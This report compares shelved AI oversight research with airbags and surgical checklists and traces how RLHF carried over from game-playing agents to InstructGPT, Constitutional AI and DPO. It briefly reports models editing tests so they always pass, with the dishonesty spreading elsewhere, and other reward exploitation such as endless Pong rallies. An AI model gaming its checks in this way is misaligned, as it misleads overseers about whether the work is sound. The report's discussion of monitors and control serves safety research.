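# Disanalogies between shelved engineering safety devices and shelved AI oversight research

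## The comparison and its main claims

Some safety devices came into general use long after they were invented. Car makers took decades to make airbags standard, and surgeons adopted checklists long after pilots did. The same may happen with research on scalable oversight, which develops methods for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot reliably check unaided. Most of this research remains in published papers, but developers may want it later.

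Four claims count against this hope. The first is that oversight methods are part of a model's training, so nobody can add one to a finished model. The second is that a method made for one architecture (the structure of a model's computation) or one training pipeline (the sequence of data, objectives and training stages that produces a finished model) stops working when developers change either. The third is that as long as no developer uses a method, nobody tests it on frontier models (the most capable models at a given time). The fourth is that a method with these limitations will not be ready when developers need it. The main reply is that the ideas behind a method can carry over to new systems even when the implementation cannot. Different writers made these points for different purposes, and not all of these writers draw the pessimistic conclusion.

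### How developers make a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual stages of a model's development. A model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Most leading models use the transformer architecture, which has a mechanism for picking out the parts of the input that matter most. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

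The later stages, called post-training, shape how the model behaves. In fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts towards outputs that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, on those comparisons to do the scoring. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the final answer and base the score only on whether it is right, which is called an outcome-based reward. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. They then combine it with filters, tools and a user interface, release it, and often keep fine-tuning it.

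Models trained on scores of this kind can learn the wrong behavior. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on supervising models through structured argument, gives the example of slightly misconfigured software engineering training tasks. Models often learn to edit the tests so that they always pass, and in some cases the dishonesty has spread to settings unrelated to code. Much oversight research aims to design better scores.

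According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Many models now write out a chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer.

### Where an oversight method can attach

A safeguard's interface is the set of features it depends on in its host system. An oversight method for AI can attach at the training signal, the model's outputs, its internals or evaluation, and the requirements for using the method differ at each point.

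Some oversight methods supply the training signal by judging the model's work, and developers use that judgment as a reward or a label. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates producing the signal, which it calls amplified oversight, from using it. The signal should be as good as one from a human who understood all of the system's reasons for an output, and developers must then apply it in training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives two examples. Iterated amplification builds a signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier subquestions, and weak-to-strong supervision trains a strong model on labels from a weaker one. Some interventions come earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to the pretraining data. All of these methods require access to the weights and training code, and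 a great deal of computing power.

Output monitoring takes place while the finished model runs. A person or another model checks what it writes or does, sometimes including its chain of thought, and flags or blocks what looks wrong. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) groups such monitors with other external mechanisms that spare developers the expense of retraining. A monitor needs little from the model beyond its outputs, although one that checks the chain of thought also needs the model to reason in readable text.

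Inspecting a model's internals means examining its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. For instance, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on these activations to detect a property such as deception. A probe trained on one model may not work on another.

Evaluation means giving the model test tasks and recording what it does. It leaves the model unchanged, though a developer may use the results to decide whether to release it. An outsider can run many evaluations with only an ordinary customer's access.

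A single oversight idea can be used at more than one stage. For example, two models arguing before a judge can produce a reward during training, and after release they can help a person decide whether to accept an answer.

### What counts as shelved

In this report, shelved research means published work that, as far as the public knows, no developer uses to train or supervise its released models. Some shelved methods have not been used at all since the paper that introduced them. Others are used only in experiments, including by developers' own staff, and no product depends on the results. A third group has reached products in altered form, though the original methods remain shelved. Feedback written by AI, which developers have used in place of some human feedback, is a partial exception of this kind.

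In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield see progress on scalable oversight in limited scenarios but "no documented case" of frontier AI companies using such protocols in production. This statement comes from their review of related work, not from a survey of the companies.

How widely the statement applies depends on the definition of scalable oversight, and Bodkin and colleagues cite two. The older definition, from Amodei and colleagues in 2016, is the problem of using limited human oversight effectively to align a model's training. Ordinary RLHF, a standard part of post-training, arguably fits that description, because a reward model trained on a limited number of human comparisons can score far more outputs. The newer definition, from Bowman and colleagues in 2022, concerns systems that may outperform their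 supervisors at most of the relevant skills. The statement is plausible for protocols designed for that problem, such as debate, but would be wrong if applied to every technique that saves human labour.

Secrecy also limits what can be concluded. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers know little about how developers build and safeguard most advanced models, and even less about systems that companies use only internally. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of what developers disclose, lists training data and training compute among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. A method that supplied a training signal would leave its traces in this part of the process, so the lack of documentation is weakest as evidence that the methods most in question went unused. Arb Research likewise cautions that its third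 annual review of technical AI safety, which covers a year of papers and forum posts, drew only on public information and that its picture is off by an unknown amount. The lack of documentation is still some evidence, because developers like to publicise their safety work, and a company that had trained its flagship model through debate would have had good reason to mention it.

### The case for each claim

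Much of the best-known oversight work has to be applied during training, but not all oversight does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* even defines scalable oversight as the design of training protocols. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), however, presents a protocol with formal guarantees that works at deployment, for AI agents that take a sequence of actions. A training method can also be adopted late if it fits into post-training. Developers repeat post-training, including after release, so they can add the method in the next round without a new pretraining run.

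The larger obstacle is that a technique can be complex to implement and can reduce capability. *Alignment Pretraining* calls these burdens a "safety tax" and recommends that researchers design techniques to fit existing pipelines, because developers are more likely to adopt them when the tax is low. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which compares alignment techniques by how they fail, places iterated amplification among those with a high tax, which private developers will probably not accept for fear of falling behind.

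Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reaches a similar view by considering a company's internal politics. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he imagines a careless developer where about ten employees take the risk of misaligned AI seriously. He assumes that they have perhaps 3% of the company's computing power and that colleagues will undo any measure that makes their own work harder. Techniques tightly coupled to other people's work would then have to be very simple, and training the main model affects more people's work than almost anything else. One commenter on the essay objected that almost nothing useful leaves everyone's workflow unchanged, though monitoring the company's internal use of AI after the fact might be an exception. If the commenter is right, methods applied outside training have an advantage over training methods, but a smaller one than Shlegeris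 hoped.

Oversight methods can become obsolete because AI moves to a different computational substrate, or because models and the way people use them gradually change. Arb Research records the view, held within one research agenda, that probes and steering (altering a model's activations to change its behaviour) assume a stable substrate and will not transfer if later AI runs on something else, such as brain-like hardware. So far the substrate has been stable, and the transformer, introduced in 2017, still underlies most leading models. There is more evidence of gradual obsolescence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that monitoring signals are increasingly hard to keep up to date as models and their users change together. This problem also affects methods that were never part of the training pipeline, so it is a poor reason to single out training methods. Its seriousness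 depends on whether the method can be repaired. A probe that researchers can refit to each new model needs only maintenance, whereas a chain-of-thought monitor stops working if models no longer reason in text.

The lack of testing is partly due to limited access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, observe that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment. Such access is enough to evaluate a model but not to trial a training method, which requires training the model. Outsiders therefore work with proxy models, which are smaller or cheaper stand-ins for the model they care about. Closer access is recent and narrow. In March 2026 one employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. Later that year METR and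 Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident, but could not query the model involved. Neither visit included a trial of a new training method. Charnock and colleagues want future evaluators to assess, among other things, whether current alignment techniques are likely to remain effective for more capable models.

Even new work has such gaps. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports methods for reducing ten known alignment failures, but notes that nobody tested whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers usually train models this way, so the gap affects whether the methods would work in practice. The claim should still be limited to published tests, since developers can try a method on their best model without publishing the result.

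The claim about unreadiness needs a further premise, that rebuilding and testing a method takes longer than the time between the first serious demand for it and the point when it is needed. Obsolete code matters little if a team can rewrite it in a month, and even up-to-date code is little help if nobody knows whether the method works. Another commenter on Shlegeris's essay took the strict view that techniques count only if developers deploy them in time. Shlegeris asks for research now on techniques that a small team could apply with a low budget, and for "exportable research" that people outside a careless company could hand to those inside it. His advice assumes that researchers can prepare a method for late adoption. If they can, time on the shelf does less damage than a design that ignored the eventual user.

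### The reply that ideas transfer

An idea can remain useful after every system it was tested on has fallen out of use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* is a small example, since part of its protocol comes from work on cautious agents in tabular reinforcement learning, a setting so simple that the program can keep a table with an entry for every situation it may encounter. Researchers then applied the idea to agents built on large language models, although almost none of the original implementation could have been reused.

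*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* gives a different form of the reply, for work that may not mature before AI systems take over much of the research. People can direct those systems better in lines of research they already understand, so partial results have value as guidance even if no one ever applies them. The essay is mainly about theoretical fields such as decision theory, and contrasts them with interpretability and the control of untrusted models, which it describes as more likely to be useful soon. The argument is therefore weaker for shelved engineering work, where much of the value may lie in data, tuning and practical knowledge that a paper does not pass on.

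The table sets out what would move a fair-minded reader on each point.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight methods must go into training | Methods added after training do markedly worse at the same task | A developer supervises a released model well with a method that it added after training |
| Changes of architecture or pipeline make methods obsolete | A method fails after such a change, and refitting does not restore it | The method works across several generations of models with routine refitting |
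| Unused methods go untested on frontier models | Published trials stop at proxy models, or later trials at the frontier contradict them | Developers or embedded evaluators publish trials of unused methods on current frontier models |
| Shelved methods are unready when demand comes | A developer wants a method after an incident and has to do without it | A developer takes a method from paper to product in the time available |
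| Ideas transfer even where implementations do not (the reply) | Builders of a later system draw on the earlier work and save time by it | Builders find the idea again on their own, or gain nothing from the earlier work |

Adopted methods are easier to find than abandoned ones in both engineering and AI. A list of late successes can show that late adoption happens, but estimating how often it happens would also require counting the devices that nobody ever adopted.

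## Airbags and surgical checklists

A shelved safeguard keeps its value if the things it depends on change little in the meantime, and if people can find out how well it works before adopting it widely. Airbags met both conditions fairly well, and surgical checklists met them in part. But neither was ready to use as it stood. Carmakers had to fit the airbag to each car model, and they redesigned it after the first versions killed children. Hospitals introduced nearly the same checklist and got very different results.

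### How an airbag works

A frontal airbag must fully inflate before the person it protects has moved far. *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006), a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, describes a car hitting a rigid barrier at 30 miles per hour. The bumper stops at once and the metal behind it starts to crumple, but for about the first 50 milliseconds the cabin and the people in it keep moving at close to 30 miles per hour. The cabin comes to a stop over the next 50 to 75 milliseconds, but anyone without a seat belt keeps moving and strikes the steering wheel or instrument panel.

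First, sensors measure how sharply the car is slowing down, and a control module uses their signals to decide whether the crash is severe enough to need the airbag. In a barrier crash at this speed, it has roughly 15 to 20 milliseconds to decide. The decision is difficult because, as *Electronic Crash Sensors for Restraint Systems* explains, the speed of the passenger compartment changes very little in the first few milliseconds. The module must distinguish a serious crash from a rough road or a minor bump with almost no information.

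When the module triggers the airbag, an electrical signal ignites a propellant, traditionally sodium azide, which produces nitrogen gas. Some designs release compressed argon instead or as well. The gas fills the fabric bag in about 30 milliseconds, pushing it out through a cover in the steering wheel or instrument panel.

The person then moves into a bag that is already inflated. Ideally it is soft enough to spare the head and neck and firm enough to slow the chest. The body pushes gas out through vents, so the bag gives way gradually and does not throw the person back. The seat belt, the steering column and the crumpling front of the car also absorb some of the energy. If the person is not wearing a belt, the bag has to absorb more of it and may have to do so sooner.

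The speed of inflation also makes the bag dangerous. For the bag to have enough pressure when full, its pressure must be much higher when it starts to open. Kahane puts the greatest risk within two or three inches of the cover. Someone sitting normally is well outside that zone, but a child who has slid forward under braking may be inside it.

### What stayed the same, and what engineers could test

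The airbag's interface consists of crash forces, the human body and cabin geometry, all of which changed slowly. A driver in 1995 had the same kind of neck and ribs as a driver in 1972, and sat about the same distance from the steering wheel. In both periods, engineers used a 30-mile-per-hour barrier crash as a standard of severity.

This stability let engineers learn a lot about airbags before many people owned one. They could mount seats and part of a cabin on a sled, reproduce the deceleration of a crash, and measure the forces on a dummy. *Human Volunteer and Anthropomorphic Dummy Tests* (1974) reports 40 sled tests of General Motors' driver airbag with human volunteers and 32 comparable tests with dummies. The impacts rose in severity to the equivalent of a 30 mile per hour barrier crash in a full-size car. The volunteers suffered little more than scrapes, bruises and reddened skin.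 The dummies reacted more violently than the volunteers, which helped engineers interpret later dummy tests.

General Motors also put airbags on the road, starting with about 1,000 Chevrolets in high-mileage fleets. Over roughly a year and 19 million miles, the bags deployed as intended in nine crashes, correctly did not deploy in more than 230 lesser accidents, and deployed once when they should not have. The company then offered airbags as an option on some of its 1974 to 1976 models. The regulator set up a nationwide network to collect reports of accidents involving these cars. According to *1974 Accident Experience with Air Cushion Restraint Systems* (1975), an accident qualified if the car needed towing, a front-seat occupant was hurt or the bag deployed.

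The fleet was realistic, because ordinary people drove the cars in ordinary traffic, but it was small. In *Air Bag Update*, Smith (1977) counted about 11,000 cars and over 400 million miles, and still thought it too early for statistically valid conclusions about the safety benefit. Rare harms were even harder to detect. By Kahane's figures, first-generation airbags killed children in low-to-moderate-speed crashes at a rate of about 0.9 per million vehicle-years from 1990 to 1997. At that rate, a fleet of 11,000 cars would average one such death about every hundred years.

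Two people in the General Motors cars died because they were too close to the airbag when it opened. The 1970s bags differed from later ones, so the rate of such deaths may have differed too. The deaths were a warning that this type of accident could happen, but two cases could not show how often it would happen once millions of cars had airbags.

### What carmakers had to rework

Crash sensors were never universal across vehicles. In *Development of the Crash Sensor/Vehicle Interface*, Termaat and Freeman (1972) explain that complex vehicle features affect the crash pulse (the pattern of deceleration during a crash) and often make it hard to tell a crash from other signals. They therefore treat the sensor and the car as one system and match the sensor's capability to the vehicle.

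A small, stiff car slows more abruptly than a large one, and the deceleration also depends on what the car hits. When a car hits a pole, the deceleration can be low at first and then jump as the engine or a major part of the frame meets the pole. A sensor tuned only to flat barriers may then trigger the airbag late, after the occupant has moved towards it. Carmakers use a series of crash tests to set the thresholds for each vehicle. In the 1990s a typical airbag stayed folded below about 8 miles per hour and deployed above about 14, and between those speeds it might do either. In the 2000s engineers were still using crash simulations to decide where to put a new vehicle's sensors.

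The inflation force caused far more harm. Engineers had known since the early 1970s who would be at risk. Klove and Oglesby (1972), in *Special Problems and Considerations in the Development of Air Cushion Restraint Systems*, listed child-size occupants and people out of their normal position among the technical problems of the General Motors design. Laboratory simulations in the same decade confirmed that a bag could injure someone very close to it. *Restraint Performance of the 1973-76 GM Air Cushion Restraint System* (1988) later reviewed crashes that had seriously injured occupants of the General Motors cars. Many were frontal crashes of minor to moderate severity in which the cabin had kept its shape. Dummy and animal tests suggested that being close to the bag's housing when it deployed could cause such injuries.

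Engineers had identified the hazard but misjudged its size. Kahane recounts that analyses in the 1970s and 1980s predicted far more benefit than harm for almost every group except infants. A 1980 NHTSA analysis concluded that airbags would, on balance, give small children substantial protection. By late 1995, NHTSA had identified 30 people whom airbags had killed in crashes they would otherwise have survived. Of these, 13 were infants or children and 17 were drivers, most of them no taller than five feet two inches. Early airbags raised the overall risk of death for children up to about age ten.

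The number of deaths rose as more cars had airbags. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) lists 296 confirmed deaths up to the start of 2009:

| Person killed by the airbag | Confirmed deaths |
|---|---|
| Infants in rear-facing safety seats | 29 |
| Other children | 162 |
| Drivers | 92 |
| Adult passengers | 13 |

The worst year was 1997, with 52 deaths. The regulator estimated that airbags saved about 28,000 people over the whole period, so the device was a large success. But the harm fell unevenly. Kahane examined deaths in frontal crashes among people sitting in front of first-generation airbags. Among children up to age 12, the airbag had caused about 42% of these deaths in otherwise survivable crashes, compared with about 0.3% among drivers.

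The bags were so forceful partly because they were designed to stop a large adult who wasn't wearing a seat belt. Designers chose that strength because fewer than 15% of people in the United States wore belts in the early 1980s. The required crash test also used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man. By the early 1990s about 60% of people wore belts, according to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010). This feature of the interface had changed while bodies and crash forces stayed the same, so carmakers were fitting a bag designed for an occupant who was becoming less common.

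The remedy was to make the bags less forceful. From March 1997 the regulator let carmakers replace the barrier test for unbelted dummies with a sled test that had a gentler deceleration. Most carmakers then removed some of the propellant or stored gas. Others changed the bag's size, position or folding. Kahane reports that, on average, peak pressure fell by 13%, and the rate of pressure increase fell by 24% for drivers' bags and 18% for passengers' bags. According to NHTSA's later summary, which gives slightly larger ranges, the regulator had expected power to fall by 20 to 35%.

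These modest changes greatly reduced the number of children killed by airbags. Kahane compared cars certified under the sled test with first-generation cars over the same calendar years, 1998 to 2003. The rate at which airbags killed children in low-to-moderate-speed crashes was 83% lower in the newer group, although the regulator had expected a reduction of only 44% for children aged one to twelve. Because both groups were on the road at the same time, the campaign to move children to the back seat is unlikely to explain the gap. The overall risk of death for drivers in frontal crashes did not change detectably, with a margin from 5% lower to 4% higher, so the extra force had given the average driver little or no added protection.

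Carmakers made the change quickly because the technology already existed and they had a test to design against. Models making up about 70% of sales were certified under the new test for the whole 1998 model year, and the share rose to about 99% by the start of the 1999 model year. Later airbags added sensors that stop the bag from opening, or make it open gently, when a child is in the seat. By the end of 2008, the regulator had no confirmed case of an airbag certified to these newer requirements killing a child in a low-to-moderate-speed crash.

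### What the surgical team does

The World Health Organization's (WHO) 2008 surgical checklist has 19 items, split among three pauses in an operation. Before anaesthesia, staff confirm the patient's identity, procedure, surgical site and consent. They also check the anaesthetic equipment and ask about allergies, breathing problems and the risk of heavy bleeding.

The second pause comes just before the first cut. Everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the team confirms the patient's identity and the procedure again. The surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses say what might go wrong, and the team checks that the patient has received any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that the team has counted the instruments, sponges and needles and labelled any specimens. The team then discusses what the patient will need during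 recovery.

The medical reasons for these checks change slowly. Surgeons can still leave a sponge inside a patient, and antibiotics still work best if given before the first cut. But the checklist also depends on the team, including whether a nurse feels able to stop a senior surgeon, and this varies between hospitals and even between operating rooms. An airbag deploys without the driver's help, whereas a checklist does nothing unless people stop and talk to each other. Surgeons took the idea of reading out critical steps from pilots' checklists, but they had to write new items.

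### Two large studies and their different results

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested the WHO checklist in eight hospitals, each in a different country, including Tanzania, India, Britain and the United States. It followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals began using the checklist and 3,955 afterwards, all aged 16 or over and having non-cardiac surgery. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. Local teams introduced the checklist with training, translated it where necessary and adapted it to their own workflow.

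Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used health records from 101 hospitals across the province to compare surgical outcomes in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. Each period included more than 100,000 operations. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

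One explanation is that many Ontario teams did not really use the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in nearly all operations, but a completed form does not show that anyone paused or listened. The patient safety researcher Lucian Leape took this view in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial published with the Ontario study. He also thought that three months was too short for teams to change how they worked. If he is right, the Ontario study measured the effect of requiring a checklist, while the eight-hospital study measured the effect of using one with support.

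The eight-hospital study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements during the same months could have contributed to the results. Staff knew researchers were watching them, which can itself change behaviour. The published rates imply only about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after, so chance could have made the fall look larger than it was.

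The hospitals also differed in how much they could improve. Ontario's death rate before the checklist was already lower than the eight hospitals' rate with it. In the eight-hospital study, the fall in deaths at the four hospitals in richer countries was not statistically significant. Complication rates are harder to compare because staff in the eight-hospital study looked for complications, while the Ontario study used routine records, which can miss them.

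The margin of error in the Ontario result runs from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of death to a slight rise. The study could therefore have missed a useful benefit, but a benefit as large as the first study's is very unlikely to have occurred across the province.

Later studies give more support to the view that how hospitals introduce a checklist matters. Haugen and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, ran a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals. Surgical departments received the checklist one after another in random order, so the researchers could compare operations with and without it while allowing for gradual improvement. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this difference could have been due to chance. The trial had only two hospitals and staff knew when they were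 using the checklist, so it is strong evidence on complications in those hospitals and weaker evidence about hospitals in general.

*Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes et al., 2017) followed hospitals in South Carolina, 14 of which completed a voluntary programme that helped them use the checklist. Their death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while the rate at the state's 44 other hospitals rose from 3.50% to 3.71%. Some of the difference may be because the hospitals that finished the programme were better managed or more eager to improve. Together, the studies suggest that a checklist reduces complications where teams use it properly. Its effect on deaths is less certain and probably smaller than the first study reported.

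### Which parts of the contrast with AI survive

Airbags worked under more stable conditions than most AI oversight methods do. The dangers that engineers listed in 1972 still applied in 1995, because children's bodies and the physics of braking had not changed. An oversight method depends on how a model computes and how developers train it, and developers can deliberately change both from one model to the next. The difference is one of degree, because the transformer architecture has lasted for years, and the rise in seat belt use shows that a safeguard can become outdated even when its physical surroundings stay the same.

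The contrast in testing also holds. Carmakers could crash a real car at the speed they cared about, and they could compare dummies with human volunteers to learn how far to trust the dummies. Researchers studying how an oversight method will work on a future model can't compare their substitutes with that model because it doesn't exist yet, and outside researchers often lack access to the best current models. Hospitals could also test the surgical checklist cheaply and realistically by using it in ordinary operations for a few months. But airbags and checklists still had to be monitored after adoption. Rare deaths from airbags became measurable only once millions of airbags were on the road, and Ontario's results showed a problem that results from the eight hospitals had not.

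The older safeguards, however, did not work off the shelf. Carmakers calibrated airbag sensors for each model and reduced the inflation force in most models, and hospitals that got good results from checklists put work into fitting them to their teams. An oversight method that needs refitting to each new AI model is therefore in the same position as an airbag sensor. Its usefulness depends on how long the refitting takes and whether a trustworthy test can show that it has worked. Carmakers had such a test when they redesigned the airbag, and they finished most of the redesign within two model years.

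Safeguards outside AI can also need to be part of the product from the start. An airbag needs space in the steering wheel and instrument panel, and sensors that suit the structure of the car, so most owners of older cars had to wait until they bought a new one. NHTSA estimated that in 2009 only 82% of cars on US roads had a driver's airbag, almost two decades after carmakers began fitting them in large numbers. AI developers can retrain or replace a model much faster than drivers replace their cars. A training method that works could therefore reach most users sooner than the airbag did, even if it had been shelved for just as long.

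## Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best evidence that an oversight idea can still work after a change of architecture. Researchers developed it on small networks that played video games, and developers now use it on far larger language models with different architectures. Its history is weaker evidence about shelved research, because some of the people who developed it kept rebuilding it for each new kind of model.

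### How the method works

RLHF suits goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. For example, most readers can say which of two summaries they prefer.

First, the developer has the model produce two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developer repeats this for thousands of prompts.

Second, the developer trains a reward model on these choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. The method assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores. The chance is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Bradley and Terry published this model of choice in 1952, and chess ratings use a similar one. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the following loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

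loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 2.0 and summary B a score of 1.0. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is σ(1.0), or about 73%. If the person chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person chooses B, which had a predicted chance of only 27%, the loss is about 1.31. Training then changes the scores to raise the predicted chance of the person's actual choice. If the person chose A and the scores move to 2.3 and 0.7, the loss falls to about 0.18.

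Third, the developer trains the original model by reinforcement learning to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The full reward for an answer is:

r − β log(new probability of the answer / starting probability of the answer)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.2 and training has made summary A, which scores 2.3, four times as likely as it was at the start. The penalty is about 0.28, so the full reward is about 2.02. A strange text might score 3.0, but if training has made it a thousand times as likely, the penalty is about 1.38 and the full reward only 1.62. The penalty matters because the reward model learned from ordinary answers, so its scores for very different text are unreliable.

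### From video games to InstructGPT

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the true score. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip in which better things happened. On eight robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true score. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. Training on human feedback worked better than training on the true score in a driving game, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, but in Qbert the program never got past the first level. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour.

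Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to language, using GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI had pretrained on web text. After the model was fine-tuned on 5,000 comparisons about writing style, people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labellers used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate.

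Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used larger models and managed the labelling more closely. They gave labellers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the labellers' judgements agreed with their own. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from longer summaries, but most of the largest model's advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

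In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to the full range of requests that OpenAI's customers made. They first trained GPT-3 on example answers contractors had written, then applied RLHF. Labellers preferred the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time.

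### What carried over and what researchers rebuilt

| Part of the method | Games and robots, 2017 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Choice between two video clips | Ranking of four to nine written answers, split into pairs |
| Loss for the reward model | −log σ of the score gap, with an allowance for random errors | −log σ of the score gap |
| Reward model | Small networks with a few layers | A GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters |
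| Model in training | A network with random starting weights | GPT-3, already pretrained and fine-tuned on example answers |
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | A2C for games, TRPO for robots | PPO |
| Drift penalty | None | Yes, and the main version also kept training on pretraining text |
| Labelling | New comparisons throughout training | Mostly comparisons of answers from before reinforcement learning |

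Only the comparisons and the loss stayed almost the same. The drift penalty was a substantial addition, which Ziegler and colleagues took from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. A pretrained language model can lose its fluency if it is optimised too far for reward, a risk that doesn't arise for a network that starts with random weights. The penalty may also explain the change in labelling. In 2017, programs behaved oddly if all the comparisons were collected at the start of training. In Pong, for example, one learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. A model that stays near its starting point is less likely to produce outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on.

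The method's main weakness carried over too. A model trained on a learned reward tends to exploit the difference between what labellers reward and what the developer wants. The endless rallies were an early case, and the copied sentences of 2019 were another. InstructGPT hedged too much, which Ouyang and colleagues attributed partly to having told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts. The 2017 paper's warning was therefore still useful to researchers working on a very different kind of model.

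### The method in 2025 and 2026

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) later replaced human judgments about harm with a model's judgments. Researchers at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution. They prompted a model to answer harmful requests, criticise each answer according to one of the principles and rewrite it, and then trained a model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model chose between pairs of answers according to the principles. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and to human comparisons about helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as before. In crowdworkers' comparisons, the resulting models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained only on human feedback.

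"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" lists among its aims preparing for AI systems that people can't supervise unaided and saving the time it takes to collect new human labels whenever the training goal changes. The time saved gives a developer a reason to adopt AI feedback even if people can always supervise its systems unaided.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective, reward minus drift penalty. Mathematically, the ideal model under that objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving for r gives:

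r = β log(new probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

That last term is the same for any two answers to one prompt, so it cancels when the loss subtracts their scores. Developers can therefore put the remaining expression into the −log σ loss and train the language model on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning. If β is 0.2 and the model has become four times as likely to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the loss is about 0.51, down from 0.69 at the start. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the starting model still limits drift, because its probabilities are part of the formula. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as standard RLHF.

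DPO also shows that a more convenient version of an idea can depend more on the host system. It needs the exact probability of a whole answer, which an ordinary language model can calculate because it writes one word (or part of a word) after another. Diffusion language models fill in masked text over several passes and can only estimate that probability. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) adapts DPO to such a model by drawing more samples for each estimate, spreading them across the passes, and using the same random numbers for the new and starting models, which makes the comparison less noisy. According to the survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), the resulting model did better than the version without preference training on every type of task tested. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts a related method to the same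 family of models. These models are small by current standards, at about 8 billion parameters, but they are a useful test because the change in how the model writes broke one identifiable part of the method, and researchers repaired that part and kept the rest.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models combine transformer layers with Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a fixed-size memory. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists RLHF as one of three parts of the model's post-training, so the hybrid design did not prevent NVIDIA from using it.

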